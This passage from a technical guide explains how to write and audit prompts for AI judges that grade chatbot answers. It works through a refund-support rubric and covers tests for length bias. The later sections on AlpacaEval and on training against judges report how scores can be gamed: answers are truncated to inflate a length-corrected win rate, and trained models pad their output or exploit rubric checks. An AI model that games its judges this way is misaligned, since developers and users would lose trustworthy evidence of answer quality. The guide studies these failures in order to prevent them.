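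Choosing one expert settles whose standard the judge should apply and gives people who object someone to appeal to. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that people have no one to appeal to when a model alone decides what a disputed word means. Choosing an expert doesn't show that other people would agree with the verdicts.

### State the reader and the purpose, and supply the facts

Describing the reader and the purpose usually takes two or three sentences, and they determine which checks belong in the prompt. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot, where "helpful" might mean responding within five seconds, giving next steps the customer can take, and avoiding jargon. Another prompt writer might not care about speed. Whether a word is jargon depends on who reads it, so the jargon check only works if the prompt describes the customer.

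Facts that apply to every question, such as the refund policy, can go into the prompt once. When each question needs different facts, the prompt's author can write a grading note for each. *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge with Grading Notes* (Liu, Zaharia and Datta) describes how the data company Databricks does this for an assistant that helps programmers. A note is a few sentences about what a good answer must contain, much shorter than a complete model answer. It can allow for several correct solutions.

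One question, for example, was how to delete all the tables in a schema (a named group of tables in a database). According to the note, the answer should either list the tables and then delete each one, or suggest deleting the whole schema and explain the risks. The note also rules out one error, treating tables as "views", which are saved queries. A judge that doesn't know the product could easily miss that error in a fluent answer.

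The team took a few days to write notes for about 200 real uses of the assistant. Two judges then decided, with and without the notes, whether each answer was effective. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human verdicts on the answers of two models.

| Judge | Llama 3 70B's answers, no notes | With notes | GPT-4o's answers, no notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.7% | 96.3% | 78.8% | 93.1% |
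| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.3% | 91.3% | 77.5% | 84.4% |

Without notes, the judges did little better than a rule that calls every answer effective, which would have agreed with people 71.9% and 79.4% of the time. A version of the MT-Bench prompt and a prompt with two examples each changed agreement by less than 2 points, because neither could make up for the judges' lack of knowledge about the product.

GPT-4 Turbo still made errors with the notes. It became stricter than the human raters, accepting 68.8% of GPT-4o's answers while they accepted 79.4%. Liu and colleagues also warn that some of the same engineers wrote the notes and judged the answers. If a note favored one solution to an ambiguous question, the human raters may have favored it too, which would inflate their agreement with GPT-4 Turbo.

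Some facts are not in any document. Langfuse gives the example of an assistant that tells a customer "Your refund of $200 has been processed" when no refund exists. A judge that reads only the conversation can't tell that this is false, but a program can look for the payment in the company's records.

### Replace adjectives with things a reader can point to

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software framework for judging with rubrics, adopts a rule from education that each level of quality should be described by what a marker can observe. A marker can count sources to check "The response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", but has to decide what "excellent" means to check "The response demonstrates excellent research". The criterion about sources may still be the wrong check, since three irrelevant sources would satisfy it. *Autorubric* therefore also says that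 each criterion should match the quality it is meant to measure, and warns against substitutes such as length or formality.

Even published advice on judge prompts often defines criteria only with adjectives. Commey contrasts a vague prompt, in which the judge only has to pick the better response, with an "effective" one, in which the judge scores each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, justifies the scores and names a winner. The second prompt is better because its writer can at least see which quality the judge thought was lacking. But it explains clarity as "well-organized and easy to understand" without mentioning a reader, and conciseness as "appropriately brief without unnecessary filler". The judge still has to decide how brief is appropriate and which words are filler.

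A judge comparing the refund answers could score B higher for completeness and A higher for conciseness, and the prompt has no rule for choosing a winner from those scores. It also has no place for the company's policy, though elsewhere in the same report Commey recommends giving judges a reference answer.

Vague checks may also make verdicts depend on the wording around them. Pan, Yang and colleagues gave each check to a judge in six prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. They compared disagreements among the six verdicts with correct labels on a separate set of answers, then gave less weight to checks that produced such disagreements. Combined with a majority vote across the six prompts, this helped all three judges choose the better answer more often on all five collections they used. For one judge and collection, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 69.8%. The researchers expect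 checks on tone and helpfulness to be less stable than checks on format, though they support this with an example and earlier work rather than a count of reversals for each kind of check. A prompt writer can apply the same idea with less work by rewording a check and reviewing any verdict that changes.

Autorubric's instructions to the judge are a good example of careful wording. The judge receives one criterion and decides whether the answer contains what it describes. The procedure is the same for good features and errors, so the judge never has to work out whether "yes" is good or bad. An answer that mentions an error only to warn against it doesn't count as making that error. For example, Answer C meets the error criterion "states that annual plans have a 14-day refund limit." An answer that says "The limit is 30 days, not 14" does not, although it contains both numbers.

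The instructions also tell the judge to be "strict about factual accuracy but flexible about wording" and to quote the text that supports its verdict. They allow the judge to accept that an answer satisfies a criterion through "context, tone, or logical implication", which may be too generous for some purposes. If the criterion is that the customer learns how to claim, for example, a hint is not enough, and the person writing the criterion would have to state that. Rao and Callison-Burch tested several settings of their framework, such as the number of judges, but did not test these instructions separately.

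### Exclusions and conflicts

A judge given an explicit criterion may still react to other features. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that four of five judges clearly favored answers with headings, lists and similar markup over plain text with the same content. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. An author who doesn't care about formatting should say so in the prompt. Langfuse suggests putting the exclusion next to the criterion, as in "The response cites at least one source document. Ignore formatting issues." However, judges don't always follow such instructions.

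Two good checks can favor different answers, as they did in Pan and Xia's campus example, so the prompt needs a rule for resolving conflicts. The simplest rule is an order of priority, such as failing any answer with a false statement, however useful the rest is. The prompt's author can also write an exception into a check or tell the judge to call the answers tied. Choosing a rule is easier with real answers, because the author can see which ones each rule would reject.

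### Examples near the pass mark

Examples can show a distinction that the author finds hard to describe. Carter's slowest-trace case is useful because the query was nearly right, and the judge would have learned little from an obviously broken one. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a 2026 study in which representative examples brought judges' decisions closer to people's, while overly complex rubrics moved them further away.

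The gains from examples were modest in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests. On 819 verdicts about students' chemistry answers, five examples per criterion raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong. In a test on chatbot answers, removing the examples lowered two judges' accuracy by 0.6 and 2.7 points and raised the accuracy of a third, much weaker judge by 2.1 points. Rao and Callison-Burch balanced their examples between verdicts but did not compare borderline examples with obvious ones, so the advice to choose examples near the pass mark is based on reasoning and practice.

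Each example should include the reason for its verdict, and the judge should write its own reasons before giving a verdict. In Soumik's experiments, requiring step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points. None of the other four judges showed a statistically significant gain from this change alone.

### Allow "cannot tell"

A judge that must choose between "yes" and "no" has to guess when the prompt doesn't contain the information it needs. Langfuse and Autorubric therefore allow a third verdict. Autorubric limits it to cases where the judge lacks evidence, for example because an attachment is missing. If the response doesn't do what the criterion describes, the verdict is "unmet". Without that limit, a judge could use the third verdict to avoid every difficult decision.

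The author also has to decide how the third verdict affects the score. Suppose an answer meets two of three equal checks and the judge can't assess the other. The answer scores 100% if the program skips that check, as Autorubric does by default, 83% if it gives half credit, and 67% if it gives none. Skipping can reward an answer for making claims that nobody can verify, which would be dangerous in a refund judge, so it is safer to send such answers to a person.

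### The refund criterion in full

Suppose the author's first prompt is "Rate the helpfulness of this answer from 1 to 10." This author wants fewer follow-up messages, and starts by grading the three answers from the original example:

- Answer A fails. It is true, but the customer will write back to ask how to claim.
- Answer B passes. It explains how to claim and when the money will arrive. The sentence about monthly plans is no use to this customer.
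- Answer C fails. It tells a customer who can have a refund that there isn't one.

A real author would grade 20 or 30 answers, but these three already supply most of the following prompt:

> You are checking a reply from a software company's support assistant to a customer. The customer is not technical and is reading the reply in a chat window. The reply should save the customer from having to write to us again.
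>
> These are the facts. Annual plans are refundable for 30 days from purchase. To claim, the customer goes to Billing and chooses "Request refund". The money reaches the customer's card within a week. Monthly plans are not refundable, but customers can cancel them at any time.
>
> For each of the four checks below, first quote the words in the reply that decide it, or write "nothing found". Then answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".
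>
> 1. Does everything the reply says about refunds agree with the facts? One contradiction is enough for "no". If there is no contradiction but the facts do not cover a statement about refunds, answer "cannot tell".
> 2. Does the reply say whether this customer can still get a refund? Ignore whether the statement is true, because check 1 covers that.
> 3. If the facts allow this customer a refund, does the reply name the page where the customer can claim it? A hint is not enough. If the facts rule out a refund, answer "yes". If you do not know which plan the customer has, answer "cannot tell".
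> 4. Does every sentence answer the customer's question, help the customer claim, or say when the money will arrive? Ignore one greeting or apology.
>
> Ignore tone, formatting and length in every check.
>
> If check 1, 2 or 3 is "no", the verdict is "fail". If none of these is "no" but at least one is "cannot tell", the verdict is "send to a person". Otherwise the verdict is "pass". Report check 4 separately. It does not change the verdict.
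>
> Here are two examples for a customer on day 20 of an annual plan. The reply "Yes, you can still get a refund. Just ask for it under Billing" passes. It doesn't name the button, but the customer knows where to look. The reply "Yes, you can still get a refund. You can claim it in your account" fails check 3, because the customer would have to ask where.

The customer's question and the assistant's reply follow this text. The checks have numbers and not names such as "Accuracy" because labels outweighed definitions in Azizi and colleagues' small models. A careful reader who applied the prompt to the three answers would get these results:

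| Check | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agrees with the facts | Yes | Yes | No: "14-day refund period" |
| 2. Says whether a refund is possible | Yes: "Yes" | Yes: "Yes" | Yes: "we can't refund the payment" |
| 3. Names the page for claiming | No: nothing found | Yes: "Go to Billing" | No: mentions Billing only for switching off renewal |
| 4. Has no unneeded sentence | Yes | No: the sentence about monthly plans | No: for example, the offer to find another plan |
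| Verdict | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Answer C satisfies the second check because it says whether a refund is possible, even though what it says is false. If the prompt had only that check, C would get full marks. *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates that a rubric can let an error through by lacking an essential criterion or by specifying one too loosely. Here the first check prevents both problems, but only because the prompt contains the policy.

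The fourth check shows how grading replies can change a criterion. An earlier draft might have failed any reply with an unneeded sentence, in which case B would have failed along with A and C. If the author would happily send B to a customer, that result shows that an extra sentence is only a minor fault. The author then stops using the check to decide whether a reply passes, but can still use it to choose between two replies that both pass.

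The other three authors would need different prompts. The author who only wants to know whether the assistant has learned the policy would keep the first two checks, and A and B would both pass. The author who wants to control what the assistant promises would add a check that fails any reply saying when the money will arrive, and would rank A above B. The author with the small chat window would drop the third check and treat instructions for claiming as unnecessary.

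For the same reason, another company should not copy the prompt unchanged. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides forms for documenting AI judges, in which users record what they intend to measure, how the criteria represent it and what the criteria leave out. A note that this prompt ignores tone, for example, would warn a company that cares about politeness. Anyone who reuses a criterion should also consider whether its original context affects how well it fits the new one.

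The table shows how a careful reader would understand the prompt, but a particular judge may apply it differently. Bagaria and colleagues tested a small judge that often failed to apply criteria written by clinicians. Extra instructions can also make results worse. When Commey added general rules to the prompt of a small model that had to answer from sources and cite them, the model passed 9 of 30 test cases, down from 26. That model was writing answers rather than judging them, but the result is still a reason to regrade the same examples after every edit.

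### Four wordings for length

A prompt writer worried about long answers can word the criterion in several ways, and each wording gives the judge a different task. In the table, A has 8 words and B has 42.

| Wording | What the judge has to do | Effect on Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| "Ignore length" | Disregard the number of words | None, and B may still win for its detail |
| "Be concise" | Decide how short is short enough | Depends on the judge |
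| "Use no more than 40 words" | Count the words | Fails by two words |
| "Contains nothing the customer did not ask for and does not need" | Decide about each sentence | Fails because of the sentence about monthly plans |

Many judge prompts include an instruction to ignore length. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) looked at its effect on two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which compared artificial job interviews. Their prompts included "Do not consider conversation length as a factor". Longer interviews did very slightly worse than shorter ones, but interviews with longer speaking turns did better, and the effect of turn length was stronger. The researchers conclude that the instruction counteracts a preference for longer texts.

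The test doesn't fully support that conclusion because it covered only verdicts given with the instruction in place. It measured how much length still affected the verdicts, not how much the instruction had reduced that effect. Longer contributions may also have made for better interviews. With a similar instruction, some judges in the Rwandan study still favored longer answers, while the newest judges in Lukassen and colleagues' test penalized padding.

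The criterion "be concise" leaves the judge to decide how long an answer should be. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each of the 100 chatbot answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's collection was too brief, too verbose or just right. It recognized 14 of the 20 answers labelled too brief, but only 2 of the 14 labelled too verbose. A second round of labelling on half of the answers had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.51 with the first, so the labels themselves were uncertain. Both results suggest that "too verbose" is hard to apply without a description of what the reader needs.

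Commey recommends telling the judge to penalize unnecessary length, but this leaves the same question open. As an alternative, he suggests cutting the longer response to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. If Answer C were compared with the shorter Answer A, only nine words of Answer C would remain: "Thank you for getting in touch, and I'm sorry". The judge would not see the false 14-day limit.

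A word limit is the clearest of the four wordings, but it doesn't need a judge, because a short program can count words exactly. Several of Shankar and colleagues' participants did not trust their own grades on criteria such as word count. The right limit is hard to choose. One participant would have plotted the lengths of many outputs to find unusual ones, which might be rambling. In the refund example, a limit of 40 words rejects B, and a limit of 45 accepts it despite its needless sentence. A limit of 25 would reject B even without that sentence, since the useful part has 29 words.

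The fourth wording describes the fault directly. It penalizes the sentence about monthly plans in B and would also penalize the offer of another plan in C, but it allows the instructions for claiming, which the customer needs but didn't ask for. None of the studies described here has tested this wording. The newest judges penalize redundant sentences, which suggests that they can detect material that adds nothing. But the sentence about monthly plans adds new information, so to penalize it, a judge has to identify what this customer needs.

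"Need" is also as vague as "helpful" until the author defines it. The fourth check in the refund prompt defines it by listing three things a sentence may do: answer the question, help with the claim, or say when the money will arrive. If the chat window can hold only 40 words, the author can use both a program to count the words and a judge to find the sentences the customer doesn't need.

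## How to check whether a judge follows the criterion or the length

However carefully an author words a criterion, only the judge's verdicts can show whether the judge follows it. Four tests are useful, and each usually costs more than the one before:

1. Plot the judge's scores against the lengths of the answers.
2. Pad and shorten some answers, and judge them again.
3. Reverse the criterion, and see whether the verdicts reverse.
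4. Compare the verdicts with human labels that played no part in writing the prompt.

The first check needs no new verdicts. The second and third need perhaps a few hundred, plus a person to review the altered answers and criteria. The fourth can take an expert days.

It helps to run the unchanged prompt twice first, because the changes on repetition are the baseline for the padding and reversal tests.

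A judge can give consistent verdicts but inconsistent reasons for them. In a 2026 study, judges checked whether answers followed instructions. When the instructions involved counting, such as word limits, the stability of the judges' reasons fell as low as about 19%, because the judges kept giving different numbers. It was above 90% for instructions about extracting particular items. The study, *The Stability Trap*, recommends using code for everything that code can check.

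### Score, length and quality

A plot of score against length is more informative if it compares answers to the same question. Easy questions may get short answers with high scores, while hard questions get long answers with low scores. The whole plot can then slope downwards even if, for every question, the judge gives longer answers higher scores. Subtracting each question's average score and average length before plotting removes this effect.

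If the judge also scores separate criteria, the same data allow a second check. Feuer and colleagues measure how well those scores predict the overall verdict, which they call "schematic adherence." A prompt writer can extend their test by adding length as another predictor. If the prediction clearly improves, the overall verdict depends on something related to length that the judge did not record under any criterion.

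Neither check shows whether the longer answers deserved their scores. A partial correlation estimates how closely score and length would be related among answers of equal quality, but it needs quality scores from experts for at least a sample. Suppose score and length correlate at 0.50, score and expert quality at 0.60, and length and expert quality at 0.30. The partial correlation is then

(0.50 − 0.60 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.30²)) = 0.32 / 0.76 ≈ 0.42

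If the judge rewarded only quality and the better answers happened to be longer, the expected correlation between score and length would be 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. Subtracting this leaves 0.32. The denominator adjusts for the variation in score and length that quality explains. In this example, quality explains little of the link between score and length.

The result depends on the experts' scores. If only 60% of the variation in those scores reflects real quality and the rest is noise, the noise weakens both correlations with quality. Without it, they would be about 0.77 and 0.39, and the partial correlation would drop to 0.34. Careless experts can therefore make a judge look more biased than it is. Experts who like long answers have the opposite effect, because part of the judge's bias then counts as quality. With only 50 answers, the result is also imprecise, and a partial correlation of 0.42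 has a 95% range of about 0.16 to 0.63.

### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

Statistical adjustment can also correct a judge's results. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for AlpacaEval, the 805-instruction test that Hu, Song and colleagues later modified. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average probability is the tested model's win rate.

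Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the judge's past verdicts:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−(M + L + I)))

M describes how good the model is compared with the baseline. I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction, since the baseline does better on some tasks than others. L is the length term:

L = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

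The regression estimates φ separately for each model, and a large φ means that the model's longer answers win more often. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in length has a smaller effect. If M and I are 0 and φ is 1, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's has a 68% chance of winning, and one that is two standard deviations longer has a 72% chance.

To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set L to zero and recalculate the probabilities, without rewriting any answers or running the judge again. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

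To test the correction, they told several models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary. The table shows the win rates in percent before and after the correction.

| Model | Brief: before | Brief: after | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | Wordy: before | Wordy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
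| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

The correction shrank the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's wordy and brief answers from 41 points to 10. Before it, Claude 2.1 could overtake the older GPT-4's ordinary answers by a wide margin just by writing more, but afterwards the two were level.

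The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase is encouraging but not conclusive, because its p-value of 0.07 is slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

### Whether the correction removes deserved credit

Longer answers may often win because they contain more useful information, but the regression includes length and no measure of useful content. If a model's longer answers win because they explain how to claim a refund, the regression attributes those wins to length, and setting L to zero removes the model's credit for them.

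The human comparisons that Hu, Song and colleagues collected support the objection. People chose GPT-4's concise answers over its ordinary ones 10.8% of the time, and its detailed answers 61.6% of the time. Dubois and colleagues' uncorrected figures for brief and wordy answers, 22.9% and 64.3%, are much closer to these than their corrected figures, 41.9% and 51.6%. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the correction seems too large for answers of this kind.

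The correction's supporters can reply that AlpacaEval is meant to rank models, and that the correction moved its ranking closer to people's votes. The corrected scores also still give some credit for content, since GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers score 8 points below its ordinary ones. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that equal length is a simplifying assumption. AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because people showed similar preferences in the early data. The lack of one became a problem once the test was a public leaderboard and models could gain places by writing more.

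The reply is convincing for a public leaderboard, where developers have a reason to pad answers, but it does not help the author of a refund judge, who needs to know whether Answer B's extra sentences are worth having. A positive φ is also no better evidence of bias than an upward slope in the plot.

Developers can exploit the correction too. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the corrected win rate rose to 25.9%, although the raw rate was 3.7%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%. Another popular method, which averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter ones, was far more vulnerable to this trick.

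### Changing the length of the better and the worse answer

Padding tests give better evidence of whether length itself affects the judge's choice. The author starts with pairs in which one answer clearly meets the criterion better, then pads the better answer in one copy of each pair and the worse answer in another. The judge should assess every pair in both orders. A person should confirm that the padding adds nothing but length, and a program should count the words to confirm that the answer got longer, because models asked to expand a text sometimes shorten it.

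Suppose a judge chooses correctly in 95% of the pairs where the better answer is longer, and in 75% of those where the worse answer is longer. If every verdict follows the criterion, length or pure chance, these two figures give the share of each. Length decides 20% of the verdicts, which is the gap between the two figures. The criterion decides 70% and chance 10%, because chance verdicts are right half the time (70 + 20 + 5 = 95, and 70 + 5 = 75). A negative gap would mean that the judge penalizes length. With 50 pairs of each kind, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, and with 200 of each kind, about 7.

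A test that shortens an answer needs two shortened versions. In one, the author removes only material the criterion doesn't call for, such as Answer B's sentence about monthly plans. In the other, the author removes something the criterion requires, such as the instructions for claiming. A judge that follows the criterion should give a lower score only to the second version. If it lowers both scores about equally, it is probably scoring length or giving credit for the sentence about monthly plans regardless of the prompt.

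A judge can pass these tests and still not follow the criterion, since it might ignore length but reward politeness. The tests can also make a judge look biased when it reasonably marks down a padded answer for being worse to read. LLMBar, a ready-made set of 419 pairs, covers more kinds of distraction. In each pair, one answer is clearly better and the other has some superficial appeal. *Judging the Judges* used 200 of these pairs.

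### Reversing the criterion

If a judge follows the criterion, reversing the criterion should reverse the verdict. To test the refund judge, an author could first write that the customer wants only a yes or no, and then that the customer wants every step needed to claim the refund. The judge's choice should change from A to B. A judge that chooses B both times may be following length.

If a judge changes its choice from A to B, this shows only that it follows instructions about how much to include. The author should also reverse a criterion unrelated to length, such as whether the reply names the page for claiming. The longer reply should name the page in half of the pairs, and the shorter reply in the other half. A judge that follows length will then choose the same reply before and after the reversal.

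The reversal has to be a strict negation, since an answer can fail both a criterion and its loose opposite. A judge can also fail the reversal test even if it applies the original criterion well. The safety experiments showed that judges tend not to follow standards that contradict their training, so a judge may ignore "prefer the reply with the false statement". A successful reversal shows that the judge responds to the criterion's wording, but not that the wording expresses what the author wants.

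### Held-out human labels

Only human verdicts can test whether the criterion expresses what its author wants. In *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Chrome for Developers, Google advises developers to refine the prompt until the judge's verdicts consistently match human labels, then test it on new inputs. New inputs matter because an author who keeps editing a prompt to fit the same 30 answers may tailor it to their peculiarities.

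The people who label the new answers should not see the judge's verdicts first. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* (2026) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers labelled texts with or without a model's suggestions. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but did make them more confident and shifted their labels towards the model's. The model then scored higher when researchers tested it against those labels.

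The share of matching verdicts can also make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose people pass 90 of 100 answers. The judge passes 88 of those 90, but also 8 of the 10 that people failed. It agrees with people 90% of the time while missing most of the bad answers. Because the people and the judge both pass nearly everything, they would agree 86.8% of the time by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is only (90 − 86.8) / (100 − 86.8) = 0.24.

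This kind of leniency is common. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 models recognized valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were much worse at catching invalid feedback.

Once an author knows a judge's error rates, they can correct its totals:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate − share of bad answers passed) / (share of good answers passed − share of bad answers passed)

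The judge in the example passes 97.8% of good answers and 80% of bad ones. If it passes 92% of a new version's answers, about 67.5% are actually good. The 80% is unreliable because it comes from only ten bad answers, so a real correction needs more of them. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a fuller method based on regression. When calibrated with five human-labelled datasets, the method's largest error was 1.2%, half that of the best panel of 14 models.

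The same labels can reveal a preference for length. If the judge passes long answers more often than short ones, both among the answers that people failed and among those they passed, length is probably affecting its verdicts. This evidence is weaker than that from a padding test, because errors in long answers may be harder to spot.

### When several ratings are reasonable

Human labels are a poor standard if the criterion allows several readings. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version of their paper on missing gold labels, use "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. They express the problem as a formula:

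O = F(Eθ)

θ describes which sets of ratings people would accept after careful thought, E describes their slips of attention, and F describes how they pick a single rating when the form requires one. O is the resulting distribution of recorded labels, which is usually all that researchers have.

This can lead an author to choose the worse of two judges. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are clearly helpful or clearly unhelpful. The other 40 are long and thorough, and people find both "helpful" and "not helpful" reasonable for them, but the rating form allows only one choice and they always pick "helpful". Judge P gets all 60 clear cases right and labels the other 40 "not helpful". Judge Q gets 15 of the clear cases wrong and labels the other 40 "helpful".

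| | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 60 clear answers | 60 | 45 |
| Matches on the 40 long answers | 0 | 40 |
| Agreement with the recorded labels | 60% | 85% |
| Verdicts that people would accept | 100% | 85% |

Q matches the recorded labels better, although only Q makes real mistakes. This is because Q favors the longer answer in open cases, as the human raters do. A test against such labels therefore can't detect a judge's preference for length if the raters share it.

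Guerdan and colleagues compared the usual method of selecting a judge with one that lets raters mark every rating they find reasonable, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judges selected by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those selected by the new one. That is the largest difference they found, so it isn't an estimate of the difference a typical author would see.

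The right measure also depends on the judge's job. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers distinguish filtering individual outputs from estimating how common a fault is. A judge that wrongly passes ten answers and wrongly fails ten others reports the right failure rate but would be a bad filter.

An author can remove some of the indeterminacy by improving the prompt. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes it to instructions with too little context and poorly defined concepts. If some cases remain open, the labels have to record the disagreement, which takes more raters. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five real datasets. Capturing the range of opinion generally took more than ten raters per example.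 Many examples with a few raters each worked better for comparing a model with the majority's choice. About 1,000 labels were often enough if researchers divided them well between examples and raters.

### Google's guidance and panels of judges

In October 2026, Google published its own guidance on auditing judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes its three parts:

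- Stability: run the judge several times on the same output. Large swings in the score suggest that the rubric is too ambiguous.
- Human agreement: compare the judge with experts, using a measure that corrects for chance.
- Several judges: give each criterion to a separate judge to limit the halo effect, and run at least two different models on the same output.

Google lists a preference for longer answers among the known biases, but none of the three parts, as Lagonsin describes them, tests for it directly. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly stable, and it would agree with other judges that did the same and with experts whose labels also favored length. An author who follows the guidance should therefore add a padding test.

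Panels are the weakest safeguard of the three if the judges make the same mistakes. If five judges' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average score is about as reliable as the average from 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent judges. In the Amazon post *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

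Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, measured how often panels of AI judges are wrong. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the majority of a 17-judge panel contradicted the human label 34% of the time. On LLMBar, a five-judge panel was wrong 37% of the time. They then ranked the verdicts by risk, using the panel's uncertainty, how far each judge departed from what the other judges predicted, and how verdicts changed under a different order or rubric. Even in the half of the Chatbot Arena verdicts rated safest, 19.5% were wrong. The ranking can help an author decide which answers a person should check, but it can't replace human labels.

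A judge also needs the right material. According to ITmedia's *AIエージェントの行動が「適切か暴走か」をどう見極める？*, a Japanese article about another Google post from October 2026, Google first had a judge assess an AI agent only from its final message. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge marked three runs as failures even though they had met the criteria. For example, an agent might have checked a command's syntax before running it but not mentioned the check in its message. More human labels would have exposed these errors, but to correct them, the judge needed a record of the agent's actions.

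### Judges that train or select models

A judge that passes every test can become unreliable once its verdicts influence the answers it assesses. Suppose quality and length vary independently among a model's answers, and the judge's score is quality plus half of length, each measured in standard deviations. Length accounts for only a fifth of the variation in scores. If a developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen answers are on average 1.6 standard deviations better than the model's usual answers, but also 0.8 standard deviations longer. Training repeats this selection many times. If quality reaches a limit, adding length may be the only way left to raise the score.

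In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this effect in small models with 7 billion parameters. They trained reward models on three collections of preferences, then trained chat models to earn high rewards. On one collection, WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2% of the total gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a collection of synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions.

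They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, model judges preferred the resulting answers to those from before training 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On the synthetic conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

The judges' preference for length doesn't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer texts on WebGPT, but these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that during training, a penalty for straying too far from the original model prevented simple repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

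Removing length from the preferences was difficult. When the researchers balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers were not preferred more often, the reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. These results come from old, small, trained reward models, not prompted judges. Dubois and colleagues found a similar pattern on their leaderboard, where open models that had gone through preference training dropped the most places after the length correction.

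Training with rubrics replaces the single reward with many explicit checks, but a model can still learn to exploit them. If most checks give points for including something, as HealthBench's do, adding material is the easiest way to earn more. It also matters whether the judge applies the checks one at a time or together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, note that developers who train models on written principles typically reward them rule by rule. They believe this contributes to models' inconsistent understanding of whole rule sets, though they did not test it by training models both ways. CoCA's judge instead assessed the whole rubric in one call. Judges are usually more lenient about a rule when it is part of a larger set, so the two methods can reward different behavior even if the rules are identical.

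An author who tests each check alone should therefore test it again inside the full prompt. After each round of training or selection, the author also needs new answers and human labels for them, because the model may no longer write answers like the old ones. Some of those labels should never influence the reward, so that the author can use them to detect when the model's scores rise but people's opinion of its answers does not. The author should repeat these checks when replacing the judge with a newer version. In the post that ITmedia describes, Google recommends keeping a set of cases for which experts have defined the right behavior, and rerunning it whenever the model, its tools or the surrounding software changes.
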